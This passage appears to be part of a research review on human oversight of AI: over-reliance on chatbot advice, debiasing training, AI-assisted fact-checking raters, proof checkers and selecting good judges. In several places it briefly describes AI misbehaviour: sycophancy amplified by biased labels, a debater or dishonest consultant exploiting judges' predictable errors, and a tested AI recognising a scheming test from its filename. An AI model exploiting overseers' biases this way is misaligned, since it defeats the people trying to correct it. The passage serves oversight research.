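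This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of four-option questions and would score about 48 per cent by guessing the others. A model gets 60 per cent right, with the same accuracy on the questions the person knows. If the person answers those questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. They beat the model by 12 points without examining anything it wrote. The advantage disappears once the model answers correctly every question the person knows.

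The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement. It cannot explain the improvement on Bowman's other task, which was about long stories that people had no time to read. Nobody could have known those answers in advance, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy on that task. Even so, an experiment in which people beat the AI does not prove that they can detect its mistakes. Researchers would also have to show that people can do so on questions they could not have answered themselves.

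### Who resists wrong advice

When people lack subject knowledge, intelligence or thinking habits might still help them notice bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and an optional chatbot, secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People were right about 46 per cent of the time without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it was accurate and 31 per cent when it was faulty, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback on each question did not remove the effect.

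These figures also show why people keep consulting AI. If they gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, they do better overall as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Deferring is sensible for a user who wants good answers on average, but overseers have to catch the cases where the chatbot is wrong.

People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow the faulty chatbot. So were people who trusted AI less and people who enjoyed effortful thinking more, a trait called *need for cognition*.

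Danry and colleagues (2025) got a different result for reflection. They asked 589 people to rate how true statements were on a five-point scale, then to reconsider after seeing GPT-3's assessment. When the AI called a false news headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly less swayed, but the study used only three questions from the test.

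The tasks may explain the difference. An able person can solve a reasoning puzzle independently and see that the chatbot's answer doesn't match, but nobody can work out whether a news event happened just by thinking about it. Reasoning did help in one respect, because people were less convinced by explanations of false headlines when the explanations did not logically support their conclusions.

Recchia and colleagues tested their online participants' reasoning, which the debate experiments had not done. Numerical skill and skill at syllogisms (short logical arguments) were both associated with better final answers, but neither was a significant predictor in the fuller statistical models. Each person answered four questions, so chance alone adds about 23 percentage points of variation to a score, and the true associations could be stronger than the observed ones.

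The table gives the size of each effect. Danry's figures are the change, in points on the five-point scale, for people one standard deviation above average on the trait.

| Trait | Finding | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical skill | More accurate after consulting the AI (Recchia and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.25 |
| Skill at syllogisms | More accurate after consulting the AI (Recchia and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.15 |
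| Cognitive reflection | No significant link with accuracy (Recchia and colleagues) or with resistance to false assessments (Danry and colleagues) | Changes of 0.09 to 0.25 points in Danry's experiment, in varying directions |
| Trust in AI | More swayed by false assessments without explanations (Danry and colleagues) | 0.38 points for false headlines, 0.64 for true ones |
| Self-rated knowledge of the topic | More belief in false headlines after misleading explanations (Danry and colleagues) | 0.18 points |

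In the last row, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were slightly easier to mislead, perhaps because they were overconfident. This is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of what they know.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, has the most consistent record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI that argued for a predetermined answer. Those who enjoyed thinking most were best at resisting persuasion. But resisting persuasion isn't enough for appropriate reliance, since a person who rejects all advice also rejects good advice.

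In the same experiments, people learned which AI to trust only when they got feedback. When they found out after each conversation whether their answer was right, a consistently wrong AI persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a consistently right one. Without feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. Overseers of the hardest questions are likely to lack this feedback, because nobody can yet tell them the right answers.

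Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is one way to make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mostly among people with a high need for cognition. Recchia's participants also gave their own answer first and still deferred too much, so answering first is probably not enough when people know little about the subject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that even people with no special trust in AI may accept its answer when checking would take more time or mental effort than they have.

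People can also avoid a bad verdict by declining to give one. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes them less likely to decline, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. The AI in that experiment was nearly always wrong, so a more reliable one might have a different effect.

### Skill at working with an AI

Conversations with an AI sometimes produce better answers than either the person or the AI could give alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which was right 71 per cent of the time by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 39 per cent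 of the time by itself, still raised it by 16 points.

People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve, so they were not just copying its answers. Recchia's participants had a similarly accurate AI but failed to beat it, perhaps because they had less to contribute. Someone who remembers school mathematics can follow a calculation and notice a bad step, but few people can check a ruling on hearsay or a Lojban sentence that way.

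Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well each person solves problems with AI separately from how well they solve them alone. The two skills correlated at 0.34, which would mean that they share only 12 per cent of their variation. But most people had answered only three questions alone. Among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64, or 41 per cent of the variation shared. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Choosing overseers by how well they solve problems alone would therefore be useful, but it would miss some people who are good at working with AI.

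Those people seem to have stood out for their *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows. The researchers had AI models rate each person's messages for signs of it, such as tailoring a request to what the chatbot was likely to know. These ratings predicted how accurate people were with the AI but not how accurate they were alone, and had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative skill that was unrelated to solo skill. Since the ratings were based on the messages, they may partly measure how well people write requests.

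Getting good answers out of an AI is also a different skill from rejecting its bad ones. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment with 1,621 people, some of whom worked alone while others received written advice from an AI and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Like the people who received advice, preference labellers usually read finished answers and cannot question the AI.

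### Experts, lay people and practice

None of these experiments gave experts and lay people the same AI answers, but some results suggest how expertise helps. In Recchia and colleagues' study, experts who reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers could tell which lines of research would expose the mistake. The freelancers had the same lists of suggestions and a search engine, but could not tell which suggestions were useful.

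Recchia's team also asked the freelancers whether they had legal, medical or invented-language experience, and none of these had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weaker evidence that expertise doesn't help than it seems, because the team tested whether medical experience, for example, improved accuracy across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban. They could easily have missed an advantage on the medical ones.

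Better data on ordinary raters come from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters who could search the web judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot. The researchers compared these judgments with those of a more careful group of raters, whose verdicts they treated as correct.

The online workers, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, agreed with the careful raters 75.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers after several rounds of similar tasks, agreement was 82.7 per cent. Some of the rise may have come from better raters being more likely to return. If most of it came from practice, lay raters can close a good part of the gap on a task that mainly requires looking things up, though such practice would not teach them a subject like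 contract law.

The team's AI fact-checker scored 87.7 per cent, higher than either group of workers. The practical question therefore became what people could add to the AI, rather than whether to use experts or lay people.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences on which its confidence was high, and gave its findings to the people who decided the rest. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it reached the same verdict. People decided the 280 sentences, about 15 per cent, on which no more than 62 per cent of the runs agreed.

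On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and a majority of human raters 71.3 per cent. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent, slightly better than the AI alone. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the combined result because they made fewer mistakes on the sentences that were difficult for it.

The researchers then tried different kinds of assistance on these difficult sentences. Some raters saw the AI's search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning and verdict. They were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3 per cent for unassisted raters. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

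Showing raters only the search results and quotations worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when that verdict was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 per cent). With this help, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. Presenting two opposing cases, as in a short debate, neither helped nor misled the raters, who may have ignored them.

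The improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent probably overstates the value of the assistant, because the unassisted ratings came from the start of the project, while many of the assisted raters may already have had practice. When practised raters later worked without help, the combined system reached 90.3 per cent. At that stage, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

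In training, all raters use the same assistant, so if they all follow its verdict, they share its mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct them. Developers can reduce this risk by showing raters evidence without a verdict, and by separately checking how accurate raters are when the assistant is wrong.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

When a computer can check a mathematical proof, overseers don't have to trust the AI or their own ability to follow it. Suppose an AI writes 700 mathematics papers, and 300 of them include proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician who needed a week to review each of the other 400 would take nearly eight years to finish.

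A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The author has to write the theorem and the proof in an unambiguous formal language. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, no matter how long the proof is or who or what wrote it. An overseer does not need to follow the argument, remember its earlier steps or resist its persuasive style.

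But someone still has to check that the theorem as written is the one intended. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, like 11 and 13, means that for *every* number n, there is such a pair above n. If the formal version has *some* in place of *every*, the proof takes one line, because 3 and 5 are both above 1. The checker would correctly accept that proof, and a careless reader might believe that the AI had settled a famous problem.

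Spotting the difference requires little reasoning once someone points to the word "some". In research mathematics, however, a statement may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong, and only people who know the field can tell whether they capture what mathematicians mean. Proof checking therefore makes the overseer's stamina and working memory much less important, but subject knowledge remains essential. It also leaves the overseer far less to read, since a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

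Most of what overseers judge has no such checker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where success has no clear test and experts may disagree. Expert communities can be wrong about fuzzy questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

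Tasks that look crisp can also have fuzzy parts. In one of the paper's examples, an AI writes a test to find out whether another AI is scheming, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The code could pass every automatic check, but the AI being tested might work out from the name what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

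## Whether debiasing training lasts and transfers

If bias makes overseers' verdicts unreliable, one remedy is to train the overseers. About an hour of training can make people less biased on tests, and much of the improvement lasts for two or three months. There is far less evidence that people apply what they learned without being reminded. None of the experiments described here trained preference labellers or debate judges.

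### Four ways for training to succeed

Most of this research covers *confirmation bias*, which here usually has a narrower meaning than myside bias. It means testing an idea by looking for evidence that would fit it and neglecting evidence that would count against it. People do this even with ideas they don't care about. Suppose a baker replaces the usual fat with margarine, the sugar with honey and the white flour with brown. The cake turns out well, and the baker thinks the honey is responsible. A good way to test this is to keep the margarine and brown flour but go back to sugar, because if that cake is just as good, the honey made no difference. Baking another cake with honey is a tempting test, but a worse one.

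A lesson on this mistake could succeed in four ways:

- **Immediate gain:** straight after the lesson, the baker solves similar problems correctly.
- **Retention:** the baker still solves them weeks later.
- **Near transfer:** the baker also does better on other test questions about confirmation bias, which the lesson did not cover.
- **Far transfer:** when deciding whether to buy a second shop, the baker looks for signs that it would fail, although nobody has mentioned bias.

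A debiasing course can produce a large immediate gain that neither lasts nor transfers to new problems. Overseers need the gain to last and to carry over at least to problems similar to those in the course (near transfer), because they work for months on answers that no course could cover in advance.

### What trainers do

The simplest debiasing method is to warn people that a bias may affect their judgement. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed adding an explanation of which way the bias pushes, feedback on people's own answers, and extended coaching. For anchoring, a trainer would warn people that a number they have just seen can affect their estimates, explain that it pulls estimates towards itself, show them how far their own estimates had moved, and have them practise on new problems. Explanations alone achieve little, according to a 2021 review by Korteling, Gerritsma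 and Toet, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*.

Another method is to *consider the opposite*. People make a judgement, list reasons why it could be wrong, and then decide whether to keep it. A labeller who prefers one answer would look for the best argument for the other before recording a choice.

Trainers can also teach statistical rules, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones. If two chatbots are equally good, a given one will win at least four of five comparisons 19 per cent of the time, but at least 80 of 100 less than one time in a billion. Someone who knows this rule will not conclude much from four wins out of five.

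Knowing a rule does not ensure that people notice when it applies, so some teachers work through many examples that share a structure. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) describe a university course that does this in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. Students begin with an easy case in which someone who may choose one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. They readily agree that one should compare the alternatives. For the rest of the semester, the teacher presents harder cases that contain the same mistake and asks students who miss it whether the case is like the three envelopes.

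Computer games can combine most of these methods. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared amid a fraud at a pharmaceutical company, and makes decisions that are prone to bias. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their own decisions were and solves practice problems with immediate feedback.

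### An hour of play, two months later

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared this game, which took about an hour, with a 30-minute video that explained the same biases and how to avoid them. Their first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the *fundamental attribution error* (explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation). The researchers tested 243 people before and immediately after the training, and 196 of them again eight weeks later.

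A second experiment used a similar game and video and covered anchoring, *social projection* (assuming that others share one's own thoughts and feelings) and *representativeness* (judging probability by resemblance, as in the Linda problem). Of its 238 participants, 192 took the final test after 12 weeks.

| Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall in bias score at the final test |
|---|---|---|
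| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

Psychologists often express such changes as *Cohen's d*, the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ. The first game's effect on confirmation bias was 1.09 right after training and 0.58 eight weeks later, so about half the gain lasted.

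The confirmation bias test had six kinds of question, and the game taught only three. The game's effect fell over time from 0.78 to 0.24 on the kinds it taught, but only from 0.79 to 0.65 on the others. This suggests near transfer, although it is odd that people retained more of the improvement on questions they had not practised.

Straight after training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases and telling them apart, compared with 59 for people who had played the game, but the viewers remained more biased than the players. A company that checked its training with a quiz on the names of biases might therefore choose the less effective course.

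The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test repeatedly. A later study described by Korteling and colleagues included people who watched an unrelated video. They too were less biased eight weeks later than straight after watching it, though they improved less than people who played a training game. The game was longer than the video, so its advantage may have come from its length as well as its feedback. Korteling and colleagues disregard the results on anchoring because people's answers to the different anchoring questions were too inconsistent. Several of the researchers had helped to make the games, but independent analysts checked their data.

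### A decision nobody announced

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested far transfer. They offered the first game to business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team in one of their ordinary courses. Other staff taught that course, and its syllabus did not mention the case, so the students had no reason to connect the case with the game.

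The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student decided whether the team should race on a cold day or withdraw at considerable cost. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive on its own. Another graph, with a different scale, showed the temperatures at races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

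Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had played it. The paper's abstract reports that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to make the worse choice, but these figures give a relative fall of 19 per cent. Korteling and colleagues treat the 19 per cent as the share of students who benefited, but the 13-percentage-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of that share.

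Students' grades, scores on the business school admission test and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict who chose to race. A single training session of 80 to 100 minutes apparently did help. However, a selective business school admits students with a fairly narrow range of ability, which makes a link between ability and the decision hard to detect.

The students chose when to play the game, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who played before the case scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they controlled for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. In that group, 50 per cent of trained students chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of those not yet trained.

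The evidence that far transfer also lasts is weaker. Only 57 trained students did the case more than 11 days after the game. They did it six to seven weeks later, and 63 per cent of them chose to race, nine percentage points fewer than among untrained students. In groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Withdrawing was the right decision, so training that only made students more cautious would also have looked like it improved their judgement. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues calculated that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but a second case in which racing was the right decision would have tested this more directly.

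Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a trick, looking for evidence against whatever hypothesis they were testing, rather than a general resistance to confirmation bias. The students' written reasons only partly support this, because trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. Such a trick would help an overseer who remembered it at the right moment.

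The paper also weakens the earlier evidence for near transfer. It lists a card-choosing puzzle among the three kinds of confirmation bias question that the game teaches, but Morewedge and colleagues had counted that puzzle as untaught.

### What reviews of the research found

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies of whether debiasing lasts or transfers and found 52 articles, of which only 12 met their standards. All 12 tested people at least two weeks after training, but none tested them after more than 12 weeks. Eleven used games or videos, mostly for the same six biases that Morewedge and colleagues had studied. Only Sellier's experiment measured what people did in a realistic setting unrelated to the training.

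Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that training will substantially improve real decisions. They also doubt that it can, because they think biases arise from the basic workings of the brain and from habits that helped our ancestors survive. The small number of studies supports their conclusion but not their doubt, since hardly anyone had looked for far transfer. Three of the four studies that compared playing a game once with playing it twice found that repetition helped, so stronger training might do more.

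The most recent large review, by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), found a smaller immediate gain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 studies whose results could be combined, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with no training or other teaching. At that effect size, the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students.

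This is far below the effects of Morewedge's games, which were often above 1. One reason is that Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, so gains from practising the test counted as gains from training. The reviews also disagree about particular biases. Swaryandini and colleagues found representativeness hard to overcome, but Morewedge's second game reduced that bias the most.

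In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the review, one of the review's authors says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. The review is more cautious and says further research is needed to identify the best teaching methods. It rates all 54 trials as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their design could have distorted the results.

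Training may help experts as much as students. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 116 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and included a short lecture and the motor-racing case, this time taught openly as a lesson on bias. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before training, even on questions outside their field, and both groups improved by similar amounts.

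Much bias remained after training, with average scores still above 0.35 for analysts and 0.45 for students on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment had no untrained group and gave the second test right after the lesson, so it shows only an immediate gain. People whose bias blind spot shrank were no more likely than others to show less confirmation bias. An overseer who is more modest after a course may therefore be just as biased as before.

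### A semester of practice

Longer training might produce more lasting habits. Bishop and colleagues followed 113 students who took the critical thinking course with the three envelopes and 284 who took other philosophy courses. The students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one question, the fact was that crime in Moldova fell by 3 per cent in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime.

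Sixteen months after the course, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered new questions about the same mistakes. The table gives their average ratings. Lower ratings are better except in the last two rows, where the arguments were sound.

| Argument | End of course: trained / untrained | 16 months later: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 2.3 / 4.3 | 3.4 / 5.0 |
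| Ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 2.0 / 4.9 | 3.2 / 4.3 |
| Counts money already spent as a reason to continue | 1.5 / 5.4 | 1.9 / 4.2 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 2.4 / 5.5 | 2.3 / 5.0 |
| Sound argument about a cause | 3.8 / 3.9 | 3.7 / 4.2 |
| Sound argument for a decision | 6.6 / 6.2 | 5.6 / 6.3 |

Trained students still did much better than untrained students on all four mistakes. Their ratings of sound arguments show that they had not merely become suspicious of everything. But after 16 months they rated these arguments somewhat lower than untrained students did, so the course may have made some of them slightly too sceptical.

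Three-quarters of the trained students did not take the last test, and those who did may have been the keenest. The students had also chosen their own courses. The researchers tested each mistake with only one question, always in the same format, and one of the researchers had taught the course. A former student who received such a test would probably remember the lessons. The study is good evidence of lasting near transfer, but it does not show what the students do when nobody is testing them.

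Training also lasted in forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs estimated the probability of world events. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports that brief training in probability made forecasters more accurate even one or two years later. Forecasting resembles overseeing a capable AI more than answering a textbook question does, because nobody knows the right answer when the forecaster gives theirs. But forecasters know they will be scored and eventually learn what happened, while people overseeing AI on the hardest questions may never find out whether they judged correctly.

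### What a year of mathematics changes

People have claimed since Plato that studying mathematics improves general reasoning. If so, a company could hire mathematicians as overseers instead of running debiasing courses. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, tested the claim on pupils in England aged about 16 who had just chosen their subjects for the last two years of school. They compared 44 pupils who studied mathematics with 38 who studied English literature but not mathematics, at the start and end of the first year.

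The pupils judged which conclusions follow from "if ... then" rules, such as "if a card has a T, then it also has a 7". The mathematics pupils' judgments changed significantly, but the literature pupils' did not.

| What the pupil knows | Suggested conclusion | Does it follow in standard logic? | Change among mathematics pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | Accepted it more often |
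| There is no T | There is no 7 | No | Accepted it less often |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | No | Accepted it less often |
| There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | Accepted it less often |

Three of the changes were improvements, but the last was not. Attridge and Inglis think the pupils had come to treat the rule as applying only when there is a T. School mathematics may encourage this, because solving an equation means starting from an assumption and working out what follows. Pupils had hardly any explicit practice with such rules. Only one of 929 recent examination questions contained an "if ... then" sentence.

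Debate judges need the inference that the pupils accepted less often. For example, if a software library works as one debater says, a program will print 7. The program prints 8, so the library does not work that way. Most people probably find this easier to follow than the same argument about letters and numbers, so the result does not mean that mathematicians would make bad judges. It does show that a year of study can change one kind of reasoning without improving all of it.

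The change did not come from greater intelligence or reflection. Both groups' scores on tests of intelligence and reflection rose slightly, by similar amounts, and the gains did not predict whose reasoning changed. The mathematics pupils had scored higher on both tests before the year began, so if mathematicians turn out to be good overseers, it may be partly because able and reflective people choose mathematics.

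Direct teaching does not always work better. Attridge and Inglis describe an older study in which 40 hours of training in the logic of such rules did not improve performance on the card puzzle. Dawson, Julku and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, cite research in which some mistakes about probability even became more common after people studied statistics.

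### How close overseers' work is to the training

In 2019 Irving and Askell listed several ways to train debate judges, including debiasing, practice, tournaments and *argument mapping* (diagramming how the parts of an argument support one another). They also asked whether learning to judge arguments well on one subject carries over to others. We cannot tell from the debiasing experiments, because they tested students and analysts on short problems and cases, not on the work of AI systems.

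The resemblance is weak for preference labelling. Labellers' most harmful errors include favouring confident, long or flattering answers, and none of these tendencies is among the six biases the games teach. A game could cover these tendencies, for example by showing players how often they preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. It is unknown whether players would then resist a confident tone at work.

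Learning to judge sources may be closer to what labellers do. Dawson and colleagues asked adults in Finland to read six online articles before deciding how to vote on a petition. The social standing of a source, such as a well-known news outlet, influenced judgements of credibility more than its quality did. In *Judging a text by its author*, a review of how people are taught to judge sources, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) write that readers often need explicit teaching to do this well. The same skill would help a labeller when a chatbot cites an impressive institution for a claim that the institution never made.

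Training against confirmation bias should help most where nobody presents the other side. A consultancy judge has to ask for evidence the consultant left out, and a labeller has to look for mistakes in an answer that seems good. In a debate, an opponent supplies the contrary evidence. The judge still has to take it seriously, but whether they do may depend on their myside bias, which the hypothesis-testing lessons only partly cover.

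The best evidence about overseers themselves comes from practice rather than debiasing courses. Google DeepMind raters who checked a chatbot's sentences improved over several rounds of work, though perhaps only because the better raters stayed on. Their task also changed little, so the improvement doesn't show that skills transfer to very different tasks.

### Changing the task instead of the person

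Companies have an advantage over business schools because they control the setting in which overseers work and can put reminders on the screen, whereas students must remember the lesson unaided once they leave the classroom. For example, labelling software could require overseers to enter one reason against their preferred answer before it accepts their choice. Training would then need only retention and near transfer, for which the evidence is better than for far transfer.

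Sometimes a company can remove the difficulty altogether by presenting the information differently. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of fuel use. Improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 34 to 50, though the second improvement sounds better. The difference is easy to see in gallons per 100 miles, which fall from 6.3 to 5.0 for the first car and from 2.9 to 2.0 for the second. Similarly, the software could show a reviewer that about nine of every 109 flagged actions are harmful, so that nobody has to remember a lesson on base rates.

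Paying people more for correct verdicts is a less reliable remedy. It can make them try harder, but Morewedge and colleagues warn that people who don't know how they are biased may correct in the wrong way, and stronger incentives can then make their judgement worse.

Any of these measures could also make overseers reject too much. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and an overseer rejects 8 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The overseer judges 79 answers correctly. If a course makes them more doubtful of every answer, so that they reject 20 per cent of right answers and 52 per cent of wrong ones, they catch three more mistakes but reject nine more right answers. Their score falls to 73, below the 75 they would get by accepting everything. Trainers should therefore test overseers on good answers as well as bad ones, as Bishop and colleagues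 did.

### Training against an AI that also learns

A reduction in bias on a test may overstate how much protection debiasing training provides, because the test problems are fixed, while an AI rewarded for overseers' approval adapts to the overseers.

If a debate judge always misjudges the same 2 per cent of possible steps, 87 per cent of arguments with 100 independent steps will contain at least one step the judge gets wrong. If training removed 35 per cent of these errors, matching the first game's lasting effect on test scores, 73 per cent of such arguments would still contain one. A debater who can choose among several arguments would almost always find one that exploits such an error.

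Something similar happens in preference labelling. In the earlier example of sycophancy, labellers' slight bias towards agreement, combined with strong training (β = 10), raised a chatbot's agreement with false beliefs from 20 to 97 per cent. Cutting that bias by a third lowers the figure only to 88 per cent. Because the result depends on the bias multiplied by β, training one and a half times as strongly (β = 15) would then bring it back to 97 per cent.

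Debiasing training could create a new weakness if it gives judges a predictable habit. If judges learn to ask for evidence against a claim, a dishonest consultant could offer a weak objection and answer it convincingly, so that the judge feels they have considered the opposite. No debiasing experiment described here has tested trained people against an opponent who adapts in this way.

A useful trial would randomly assign overseers to debiasing training, an unrelated course of the same length or no course. If the true effect were 0.26 standard deviations, researchers would need about 230 people in each group for a good chance of detecting it. Weeks later, without mentioning the course, they could slip AI answers of known quality into the overseers' ordinary work. They would then have to train a separate AI on each group's verdicts and measure how often each AI was right. Overseers who took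 the debiasing training might judge the first set of answers better and still be fooled by an AI that had learned from their verdicts.

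## Selecting and combining good judges

Developers could look for people who already judge well, or have several people vote, instead of training every overseer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell based their idea of "superjudges" for debate on forecasting tournaments, which had identified amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals.

### How tournaments found superforecasters

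From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments between five university teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a change of president in Syria. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and put them together in elite teams.

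The superforecasters kept their lead year after year, which luck alone would not explain. When 1,000 people guess 100 coin tosses, the top 20 average about 62 right, but they average about 50 on the next hundred. However, the superforecasters had also gained talented teammates, so selection was not the only cause of their lead. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

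Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, excluded the elite teams and still found that forecasting skill was stable. They followed 743 forecasters over 199 questions and two years. After the first 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had typically answered about 15 of those questions. The best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

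### What went with accuracy

Before the tournament, the forecasters took tests of intelligence, political knowledge and thinking style. The project also randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of about 15, and randomly chose who received training in probability.

| Trait, condition or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
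| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with forecasters' accuracy, so they accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in it. Open-mindedness added little once the researchers controlled for the other traits, training and teams.

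The figure for intelligence is probably too low for the general population, because the volunteers all had degrees and scored about as well on the Cognitive Reflection Test as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the advantage of intelligence seemed to shrink with practice. Scores on a test of pattern recognition correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. If the same happens with overseers, an intelligence test would predict their accuracy better in their first month of work than in their second year.

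Frequent updating was the best predictor of forecasting accuracy, but it may not help much in choosing debate judges, who work from a single transcript and usually give one final verdict. Forecasters who return to a question have newer information than those who don't, and updating no longer predicted accuracy when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast.

### What a one-hour test can do

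A tournament takes months, so researchers have looked for a quicker test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75 per cent of the variation in forecasting accuracy. It includes real forecasting questions and reasoning tasks, such as using base rates and revising a probability given new evidence. These specialised skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

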